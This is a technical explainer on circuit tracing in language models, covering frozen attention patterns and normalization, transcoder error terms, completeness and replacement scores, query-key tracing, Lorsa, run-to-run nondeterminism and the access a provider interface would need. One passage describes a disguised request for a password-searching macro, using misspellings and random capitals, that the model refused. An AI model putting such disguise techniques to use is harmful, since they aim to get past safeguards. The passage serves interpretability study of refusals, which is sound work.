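An ordinary backward pass doesn't solve this. The usual way to get a contribution from a gradient is to multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For the first output, 0.6, this gives 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 for the first feature and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384 for the second. The contributions always add up to zero, because lengthening the whole vector leaves the normalized vector unchanged. A researcher whose interface allowed only ordinary gradients would therefore get edges that don't add up to the activation they are supposed to explain.

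If the second feature disappeared, the first output would rise from 0.6 to 1, but the calculation with a frozen denominator leaves it at 0.6. This error may matter in practice. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially in length from layer to layer. One conjecture is that a model gets rid of old information by writing new information at a larger scale, which raises the denominator and shrinks everything written before. In a graph with frozen denominators, the old information gets weaker with depth, but no edge leads back to whatever weakened it.

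They also compared how the original model and its linearized copy respond to the same disturbance, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but over many layers their sizes drifted far apart. They suspect the missing denominators caused this drift, but they didn't test this by restoring them.

### What exactly is frozen

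For one prompt, the frozen values are:

- one attention pattern for each head in each layer, which is a table with a row and a column for every token
- one denominator for each normalization at each position.

The OV matrices still apply, so the graph shows what information a head moves. Normalization's learned gains are fixed multiplications, so they need no special treatment. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before dividing, and that subtraction is also linear.

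Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, implement this with a stop-gradient, which treats a computed value as a constant during the backward pass. They apply it to the attention patterns and normalization denominators. They also apply it to the feature activations, so that each edge measures only a direct effect, not one that passes through a third feature. The resulting edge weights are exact only if the frozen values don't change. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on a widely used open-source library, call this conditioning on the model's nonlinearities. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* freezes the same values in Gemma-3-4b-it.

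Some parts of a model need no separate freezing because they lie inside components that are already frozen or replaced. Gemma 2 limits its attention scores with a smooth cap before the softmax, and Qwen 3 normalizes its queries and keys. Both steps affect only the attention pattern, so freezing the pattern also fixes their effect. Gemma 2 also has four normalizations per layer, one before and one after each attention and MLP block, plus a final one before the logits. Google's transcoders already cover the one after the MLP block. That leaves three per layer and the final one to freeze, or 79 per position for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

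### Exporting the values or keeping them on the server

A provider can meet this requirement in two ways. It can export the frozen values so that the researcher can rebuild the linear computation elsewhere, or it can keep them on its server and apply the stop-gradients in its own backward pass. In the second case, the researcher sends a starting vector for the backward pass and receives the resulting gradients.

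Attention patterns show where each head attended, but to calculate how a feature's effect changes as it passes through the heads, a researcher also needs the OV matrices, which are weights. Unless the researcher can recover these matrices from other outputs, exporting the patterns helps only people who already have the weights. The interface may not need to return the normalization denominators, since a researcher can compute them from the vectors before normalization.

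Exported patterns also get large, because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length:

bytes = layers × heads × tokens² × bytes per number

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 8 heads each. At two bytes per number, the attention patterns for a 100-token prompt take up 26 × 8 × 100² × 2 bytes, or about 4 MB.

| Prompt length | Attention patterns | Queries and keys | Denominators |
|---|---|---|---|
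| 100 tokens | 4 MB | 16 MB | 16 KB |
| 1,000 tokens | 416 MB | 160 MB | 158 KB |
| 10,000 tokens | 42 GB | 1.6 GB | 1.6 MB |

The last row slightly exceeds Gemma 2's limit of 8,192 tokens, but it shows how quickly the patterns outgrow everything else. Nearly half of each pattern is zeros, because no position attends to later ones, and leaving these out would nearly halve the figures in the second column.

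### Why fast kernels don't store the pattern

A provider's server probably never has the full attention pattern in memory. The textbook method writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, and reads it again to combine the values. Moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic. Fast GPU programs (kernels) such as FlashAttention process the table in blocks that fit into the chip's much faster local memory. For each query, they keep a running maximum and a running sum of the exponentiated scores, correct the partial output as each new block comes in, and then discard the block. At the end, they keep only the head's output and one number per query from which the softmax's divisor can be rebuilt.

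Multiplying the queries by the keys again and repeating the softmax can still recover the attention pattern. For prompts of more than about 400 tokens, the queries and keys of Gemma 2 2B take up less space than the patterns, so a provider willing to export data would save space by sending the queries and keys instead. The provider could also recompute only the requested rows. The row for the last position of a 10,000-token prompt, across all heads and layers, takes about 4 MB.

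A server that runs the backward pass itself can freeze the attention pattern without recovering it. If the server applies the stop-gradient to the queries and keys before they enter the kernel, the kernel's ordinary backward pass sends gradients back only through the values, which is the same as holding the pattern constant. The kernel recomputes each block of the pattern as needed and never builds the full table. Long prompts therefore make patterns hard to export but are a much smaller obstacle to freezing them.

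### Gated and recurrent layers

Many recent models have more nonlinearities than the two above. Gated MLP blocks, which multiply one set of computed values by another, add no requirement because a transcoder replaces the whole block, including the gate. All the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined have gated MLP blocks.

A gate on the attention output multiplies that output by numbers between zero and one, which the layer computes from the current position's vector. No transcoder covers this gate, so these numbers also have to be frozen at every position.

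Recurrent layers have no attention pattern. They carry information forward in a running state, which they update at each token t:

stateₜ = decayₜ · stateₜ₋₁ + writeₜ · valueₜ

outputₜ = readₜ · stateₜ

The decay, write and read terms depend on the token's vector. Freezing all three at every position makes each output a weighted sum of earlier values, much as in attention. The weight of an earlier token is the product of its write term, all the decay terms since then and the current read term. Some designs also pass the values through the SiLU nonlinearity, which multiplies each number by a factor between zero and one that depends on the number itself. Freezing that factor makes the step linear.

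The Qwen3-Next models repeat a block of three such recurrent layers and one gated attention layer. An interface that could freeze only attention patterns and normalization would leave most of such a model nonlinear, so a provider would have to list every quantity in its own architecture that depends on the input.

### What a frozen pattern hides

The main objection to freezing attention patterns is that it leaves out why the model attended where it did, which is sometimes the only interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier word connect directly to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The reader learns only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word had occurred before.

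Researchers already understood this behaviour, called induction, in very small models. An attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Here the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, and the graph leaves out this step. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backward here, since older methods did explain the behaviour.

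Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens that follow the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. When the researchers searched by hand, they found three features that seemed to mark a correct answer, and interventions showed that these features had a large effect. No important path in the graph led to them, because they acted by directing attention to the right option.

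Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and that they chose case studies where it matters less. The published successes are therefore a poor guide to how often the method would work on a prompt someone else picks. *circuit-tracer* reports the same weakness from work on open models.

Frozen patterns are still good enough for some questions. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" after a text such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the last word, before the model has written the article, and they feed into features for saying "an". When the researchers set such features to zero, the model did worse on the "an" examples. The step they wanted to explain happens at a single position, so it hardly matters that the graph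 can't explain attention.

### Tracing queries and keys

Anthropic's own reply to the objection came four months after the original method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a simple function of two vectors. With W for the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score is

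scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

If each stream vector is a sum of features plus a constant bias and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs. Feature p on the query side and feature q on the key side contribute

aₚ · a_q · (vₚᵀ W v_q)

where a is a feature's activation and v its vector. The researchers list the pairs by size and read off which combinations made the head attend. The list can be long. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

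Researchers also need to know which heads to look at. In a transcoder graph, an edge that spans several layers can pass through one head or through a chain of heads in different layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They can then split the attention part of an edge into one share per head, which they call a head loading. Each loading combines the head's attention weight between the two positions with how strongly its OV matrix connects the two features.

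To do this they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. They had tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention outputs, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs. With the autoencoders, edges pass through the real MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, so the edges are only approximate and may hold only for the prompt at hand. This is a considerable drawback, since linear edges were the reason for using transcoders.

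In the "Aunt Sally" case, one group of heads copied information about "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". Later heads, which carried "Sally" forward, responded to two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key-side input of a set of these later heads, between 3% and 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because other heads otherwise compensate when the first ones stop attending.

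The method also confirmed most of the guess about multiple choice. The relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for picking an option. Suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer accordingly. But error terms still hide much of how the model worked out that 1945 was correct.

In another example, Haiku had to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow and, in a separate prompt, whether it is red. It used similar features on the word "banana" in both cases, but different heads carried them. One set of heads attended when the colour fitted the fruit, and another set when it didn't. A graph that adds up all the heads can't show this difference, even if every feature in it has a good label.

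A pair can explain why a score was high but not the whole attention pattern, which also depends on the scores of all the competing positions. Researchers have to look for important negative effects by hand. In many models, W changes with the distance between the two tokens, because these models rotate queries and keys according to position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the relevant directions directly within a head's query and key space, and can report how much of a score those directions leave unexplained.

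Query-key tracing asks more of the model than an ordinary graph does:

- the residual stream at every layer, to train the autoencoders
- the query and key matrices of each head, or an operation on the server that does their work
- attention patterns and OV matrices for the head loadings, or the loadings themselves
- a backward pass that goes through the MLP blocks, where the ordinary method stops
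- write access to the query or key side of chosen heads, to test the result.

A provider could handle the second item without releasing weights by offering a backward pass from a single attention score. With the query and the normalization denominators held fixed, the score is linear in the key-side residual stream, so one pass shows how much each key-side feature contributes to it. A second pass, with the key fixed instead of the query, does the same for query-side features. To split the score into contributions from pairs of query-side and key-side features, the researcher would replace the query-side stream with one feature's vector at a time and repeat the first pass.

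### Replacing attention as well

The other response is to replace attention layers with a trained substitute, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Lorsa, which learns to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Lorsa has far more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active on any token, and each can write in only one direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

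He et al. use so many learned heads because one original head may do several jobs, and one job may be spread over several heads. They estimate that about a quarter of their learned heads correspond to something several original heads do together. One of these handles induction for the word "you" in Pythia-160M, which the model splits almost equally between two heads. In such a case, the query-key pairs of either original head would give only part of the explanation, mixed with whatever else that head does.

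In an automated test on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the rest. The method's weak point is how it determines where heads attend. Giving each head its own small set of query and key weights hurt performance, so groups of heads share them, with 128 heads per group in the Llama model. It isn't clear that heads in the same group can be understood separately. Most Lorsa heads also never become active, which wastes much of the computation.

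A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organisations noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention-aware method on open models. By April 2026, however, users of the website Neuronpedia could generate attention-aware graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The graphs use what the research group OpenMOSS calls a Complete Replacement Model (CRM), with transcoders for the MLP blocks and Lorsa for attention. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the features and feature pairs that made it attend from one position to another.

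This design has a large advantage for a researcher without the model's weights. The query and key matrices that explain a Lorsa head's attention belong to Lorsa, as do the head's output directions, so the researcher already has them. With both attention and MLP blocks replaced, only the residual stream and the normalizations of the original model remain between two nodes, and the researcher could compute most edges without a backward pass through the original. However, the graph then explains why Lorsa attended to a position, which may differ from why the original model did. Errors in reproducing the attention output also add to those from the transcoders.

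Training Lorsa needs no new hook in the interface, because the two readings per layer that give the MLP inputs and outputs also give the attention inputs and outputs. But a head's output depends on every earlier position, so the researcher needs data from whole passages and can't save bandwidth by randomly sampling tokens from each one. He et al. used 800 million tokens per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, at two bytes per number, the attention inputs and outputs for that many tokens come to about 420 TB.

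Other designs would need even more from the model. An earlier update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, whose features combine the attention patterns of the original heads. Training them therefore requires those patterns for the whole training corpus. On passages of 1,024 tokens, the patterns of Gemma 2 2B would take about 426 KB per token, compared with 240 KB for its MLP inputs and outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a way to initialize Lorsa from the original heads' value and output matrices, which an outsider may not have.

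Researchers can also change the model instead of the tool. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues the training of GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer positions, and then traces circuits with CLTs. On ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the effects between features. This makes attention much easier to follow, but it requires permission to retrain the model, and it explains the retrained model, not the deployed one.

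## Error terms from true activations

With attention and normalization frozen, the steps between features are linear, but the features alone still don't add up to the model's output, because a transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs exactly. Circuit tracing makes up the difference with error terms. At layer l and a given token position,

eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ

where yₗ is the true MLP output on the prompt and ŷₗ is the transcoder's reconstruction. Each error term is a vector as wide as the residual stream and becomes one node in the graph. A 20-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, therefore has 520 error nodes. They have edges to later features and logits but no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph accounts for their values.

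### Why the agreement is exact, and only on one prompt

The local replacement model uses ŷₗ + eₗ as the MLP output at every layer. The first MLP block receives the same input as in the original model because nothing before it has changed. The transcoder outputs ŷ₁, and adding e₁ gives y₁, so the residual stream after the first layer also matches the original. The second layer applies the original attention patterns and denominators to this stream, so its MLP block also receives its original input. The same argument holds at each later layer, so the logits match too.

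A researcher who changes even one word of the prompt has to compute the error terms again, because they correct the transcoder's output only for the original prompt. Suppose an MLP block squares a single number and the transcoder has learned to double it. For an input of 3, the true output is 9 and the reconstruction is 6, so adding an error term of 3 gives the correct output. For an input of 4, the true output is 16, but the transcoder with the old error term gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and generally becomes less accurate away from it.

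### What an error term doesn't measure

The reconstruction loss in CLT training sums these errors across layers and averages them over a large body of text. The loss can be low even when the error on a particular prompt is large, and it doesn't show how the error varies between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed 10 active features at every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, the transcoder missed 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

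An error vector affects a later feature only to the extent that it points along a direction the feature reads, directly or through attention heads, so its length doesn't measure its influence. Draye and colleagues accordingly treat reconstruction error as only a proxy for graph quality.

A transcoder with a small error may still compute its output differently from the MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, so they test their graphs by intervention.

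### What the interface has to return

To compute the error terms, a researcher needs the MLP output at every layer and position of the traced prompt, and the MLP inputs to run the transcoder on. Both must come from the same forward pass as the attention patterns and normalization denominators. For a 100-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the inputs and outputs take up about 24 MB, far less than the training data.

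The researcher can sample positions when training a CLT, but error terms require the MLP outputs at every position. If one MLP output is missing, the residual stream at that position is wrong from that layer on, and attention carries the mistake to later positions. The first token needs error terms as well. A CLT trained on data with many first tokens filtered out, like that of Zhuo and colleagues, probably reconstructs that token badly.

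### When the numbers come from different runs

Suppose the features and frozen values come from run A of the model, but the MLP outputs come from run B. The researcher then computes

y_B − ŷ_A = (y_A − ŷ_A) + (y_B − y_A)

If the MLP outputs come from run B and the attention patterns from run A, the local replacement model matches neither run. The error node then contains the difference between the runs as well as the transcoder's own error, and nothing in the graph separates the two.

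A model's activations can differ between two runs of the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, servers group requests into batches whose size varies from run to run, and GPU programs change the order of their additions with the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect in three open models. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, changing the batch size moved the residual stream at the last prompt token by about 1% of its length in two 8-billion-parameter models and by 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In float16, a more precise two-byte format, the change was about eight times smaller. In four-byte float32, nearly all the vectors from the two larger models were identical to the last bit.

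A 1% change between runs is small compared with transcoder errors, but subtraction magnifies it, as it does rounding errors. A researcher who computes the MLP output by subtraction therefore has to take both readings from the same run. Features close to their activation threshold may also be on in one run and off in the other.

Changing the batch size slightly changes the model's predictions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the probability of the top token varied across batch sizes with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in bfloat16, and less than 0.1 in float16. These differences build up as the model generates text. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the pairs had different words. To explain a word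 late in a reply, a researcher should therefore save the exact tokens and run them through the model as fixed text instead of generating the reply again.

A mismatch in precision has about the same effect as a mismatch in batch size. In Gemma-3-4B, switching from float32 to bfloat16 changed the activations slightly less than varying the batch size within bfloat16 did, though this comparison was made on only one model. Coarser formats cause larger errors, so the one-byte storage that Draye and colleagues use for training data, with its 12.5% error, would be a poor choice for the prompt being traced. Asking a provider to switch formats can also fail. Gemma-3-4B's activations overflow in float16, and most of the values Khatri recorded in that format were not valid numbers.

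Mixing two versions of a model is much worse. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with its base model. The two models' top predictions differed on 39.2% of tokens. A hybrid with the base model's MLP blocks and the rest of the reasoning model still had a different top prediction from the reasoning model on 28.5% of tokens. Combining old MLP outputs with new attention patterns would create a similar mismatch.

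Outsiders may not know that the version has changed. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat" has referred to several versions in succession, and only one hosting company in the paper's sample disclosed the number format of each deployment. Even a dated name may not identify a single configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can change the configuration behind such a name without considering it a new model. The simplest protection is an interface that returns all the values from one forward pass, with an identifier computed from the deployed model. *Silent Updates* describes a service that already uses such identifiers.

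The researcher can also check that the edges into each feature add up to its recorded input. This can reveal values taken from different runs, but not a CLT trained on the wrong version of the model. If every value comes from one pass through the new model, the error terms compensate for the old CLT's mistakes and the sums still match the recorded inputs. The only sign may be that error makes up more of the graph.

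### The model without error terms

The plain replacement model, which Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the full replacement model, has no error terms. It uses the transcoder's reconstructions as its MLP outputs and computes its own attention patterns. Errors in each layer carry over to the next, so the transcoder's later features receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

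The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But a replacement model whose top token differs on half of these prompts can't stand in for the original in explaining a particular answer.

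This CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%. Adding features reduces the error only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the fourfold range they tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

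### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling each node's incoming edges to sum to one.

- The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features and prompt tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes with inputs. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
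- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches the output without starting from an error node anywhere along the way.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from feature A, A gets 80% from feature B, and B gets 70% from the prompt, with error making up the rest in each case. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The completeness score is a weighted average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or about 0.81. Each further step lowers the replacement score, while completeness can stay the same.

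| Source | Model and transcoder | Basis | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT | One example graph | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, PLTs | One example graph | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, their CLT | Average of 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU CLT | Average of 100 prompts | 0.897 | 0.589 |
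| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | Rounded figures | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The top two rows give the full scores for the single earlier prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT and the PLTs have almost equal completeness scores, so most of the gap in their replacement scores probably comes from path length. The capital-cities example roughly supports this, with paths that average 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Keeping 80% of the influence at each of 2.3 steps leaves 60%, and keeping 78% at each of 3.7 steps leaves 40%. The check is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

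Draye and colleagues studied much smaller models, so their higher scores don't show that their CLTs are better. The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts with easy answers and those in which the answer had already appeared. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies the scores to graphs of sparse autoencoder features and reports that both rose as conversations got longer. It leaves the explanation to future work.

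A transcoder can also score higher by using more features. The JumpReLU CLT in the table had the largest reconstruction error of the four designs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, but came second on both scores. They attributed its replacement score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others. More active features give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes, but they also give the researcher more to interpret.

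The graph that people read is less complete than the full one because the scores count pruned nodes as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

### A graph made almost entirely of errors

On some prompts, the method explains hardly anything. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with misspellings and random capital letters. The model refused. The graph showed refusal features active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Since error nodes have no incoming edges, the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

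Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt was unlike most of the CLT's training text. It is still a serious limitation for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence starts at error nodes.

Error terms may contain some of the model's real computation. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study on the forum LessWrong, examined circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the values of error nodes with those from a contrasting sentence made the model more likely to choose the other verb form, which suggests that the errors contained information about the subject.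 The result may not carry over fully to transcoders, because the most important errors in the study were in the residual stream, and removing the errors in MLP and attention outputs did much less harm.

The local replacement model behind the jailbreak graph matched the original model exactly, as it would for any graph, because each error term is defined as the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that a graph explains what the model did. If a transcoder always output zero, each error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the local replacement model would still reproduce every logit with no features in the graph.

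## Backward passes from feature to feature

With the error terms added, the graph has all its nodes but no edges yet. An edge gives the amount one node directly adds to another on a particular prompt. Because the local replacement model is linear between features, a backward pass through the original model can compute this amount exactly.

### The edge formula

Take a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, at the same position or a later one. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge between them as

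edge(s → t) = aₛ · Σₗ dₛₗᵀ Jₗₜ vₜ

- aₛ is the source's activation on the prompt.
- dₛₗ is the decoder vector that the source writes to the MLP output of layer l.
- vₜ is the target's encoder vector.
- Jₗₜ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that carries the encoder vector back from the target to the source's position just after layer l. It treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants.

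The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. If the source is at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, there are three terms, for the source's writes to layers 3, 4 and 5. Its writes to layer 6 and later layers can't affect the target, which reads the stream before layer 6's MLP block adds its output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) includes the target's layer in the sum, but that term is zero. With a per-layer transcoder, only the term for the source's layer remains.

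Everything in the formula except aₛ makes up a weight, the effect on the target of one unit of source activation. Some published versions, including the one from Draye and colleagues, have no separate factor for the activation. They give the weight rather than the contribution, unless the decoder vector is read as already scaled by the activation.

The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, the value it has before JumpReLU or a similar rule decides whether it is active. The sum is exact only if the researcher counts bias terms separately. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* states the sum without them, although its encoder has a bias, which adds a constant that doesn't come from any source. Some transcoders keep only the k strongest features at each position. For these, as *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes, the calculation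 assumes that the target was among the k. The edges explain the target's value, but not why it ranked above the features that were dropped.

### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

At each layer between the source and the target, information can stay at its position in the residual stream, or an attention head can move it to another position. Ameisen and colleagues write the Jacobian as a sum over all the resulting paths. A residual step leaves the vector unchanged. An attention step divides the vector by the frozen denominator, then multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. Multiplying the steps along a path gives that path's effect.

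Nobody could list these paths one by one. Gemma 2 2B has eight heads per layer, so there are nine options at each layer even for information that never leaves its position. Over ten layers, that makes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion paths. A backward pass adds them all up by handling each layer once. If gᵢ is the gradient at position i after a layer's attention, the gradient at position j before it is

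gⱼ(before) = gⱼ(after) + Σ Aᵢⱼ · OVᵀ gᵢ(after) / nⱼ

The sum covers every head and every position i that attends to j. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, nⱼ is the denominator at position j, and the OV matrix includes any learned gains. The MLP blocks don't appear, because the stop-gradient on their outputs blocks every path through them.

### One target, step by step

Hanna and Ameisen describe the procedure as *circuit-tracer* carries it out. For one target feature, it goes as follows.

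1. Run the prompt forward and keep the attention patterns, denominators, feature activations and error terms.
2. Place the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads, as if it were the gradient there. Taking the dot product of the encoder vector with the activations at that point and starting an ordinary backward pass from the result does the same thing.
3. Run the backward pass with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators.
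4. Read the gradient at the MLP output of every earlier layer, at every position, and at the embeddings.
5. Take the dot product of each source's output vector with the gradient at the place where it writes. For a feature, the output vector is its decoder vector times its activation. For an error node it is the error term, and for a token it is the embedding vector.

Steps 2 to 4 compute a vector-Jacobian product, which is one backward pass from a chosen vector at a chosen point. This gives all the edges into the target at once. With everything frozen, the gradient depends only on the target's encoder vector, values saved from the forward pass, and the model's fixed weights. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to diffusion models (used mainly to generate images), also uses a single such product to compute the edges from features, errors and inputs.

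The transcoder doesn't have to be inside the model during this pass, because no gradient flows through the MLP outputs, whether the model or the transcoder supplies them. The researcher can store the decoders and compute the dot products outside the model.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the prompt has two tokens. The first layer has an MLP block but no attention.

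- At position 1, the embedding is (1, 1) and the true MLP output is (3.4, 0.2). The transcoder reconstructs this output as (3, 0), using one feature with activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 0). The error term is (0.4, 0.2).
- At position 2, the embedding is (0, 0.8) and the MLP output is zero.

The second layer has one attention head. It divides its inputs by a denominator of 2, and its OV matrix sends (x, y) to (0, 2x). Position 2 attends to position 1 and to itself, each with weight 0.5. The target feature is at position 2 in the second layer. Its encoder vector is (0, 1), and the denominator before it is 1.

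In the forward pass, the stream at position 1 after the first layer is (1, 1) + (3.4, 0.2) = (4.4, 1.2). The head halves this to (2.2, 0.6), the OV matrix turns it into (0, 4.4), and the attention weight reduces it to (0, 2.2). Position 2's attention to itself adds nothing because the first entry of its embedding is zero. The stream at position 2 becomes (0, 0.8) + (0, 2.2) = (0, 3.0), so the target's preactivation is 3.0.

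The backward pass starts with (0, 1) at position 2. The transposed OV matrix turns this into (2, 0). Multiplying by the attention weight of 0.5 and dividing by the denominator of 2 gives (0.5, 0), which is the gradient at position 1. Position 2 also attends to itself, so it receives the same (0.5, 0) through the head. Adding the (0, 1) that passes directly through the residual stream gives a gradient of (0.5, 1) at position 2.

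| Source | Output vector | Gradient there | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at position 1 | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Error at position 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | 0.2 |
| Embedding at position 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Embedding at position 2 | (0, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |

The four edges add up to 3.0, the true preactivation. Half of it comes from the feature.

### Logits and embeddings

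A graph ends at logits, so some backward passes start from an output token instead of a feature. For each of these tokens, *circuit-tracer* places the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector at the end of the residual stream. Subtracting the average removes effects that shift every logit equally, since these don't change the probabilities. By default, the library uses the smallest set of top tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

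If an outsider doesn't have the unembedding, the provider could let them name a token and supply its vector on the server. Embeddings are easier to get, because the outsider can read the vectors for the prompt's tokens from the residual stream at the start of the first layer.

The target can also be another direction. Hanna and colleagues allow any function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them, which is useful for asking why the model gave "is" a higher logit than "are". Lindsey and colleagues suggest tracing back from the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept in the activations. For the interface, these options change only the vector from which the backward pass starts.

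In a model that takes images, the sources include the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that Gemma-3-4B-it has 256 of these vectors per image and that its image tokens attend to one another in both directions. A target at one image token can therefore have sources at later image tokens, and an interface that returned gradients only for earlier positions would miss those sources.

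### Why an ordinary gradient endpoint fails

A provider might already offer the kind of gradients used in training, but these start at the loss rather than at a feature, pass through nonlinearities that should be frozen, and usually end at the weights rather than at earlier features.

Training computes the gradient of a loss, usually cross-entropy, whose gradient at the correct token's logit is that token's probability minus one. If the model assigns the correct token a probability of 99%, this is only −0.01, so the gradient nearly vanishes on the answers a researcher can most easily study. An interface that accepts a custom loss on internal activations solves this problem. It also lets the researcher start the backward pass from a feature, by using the dot product of the activations and the feature's encoder vector as the loss.

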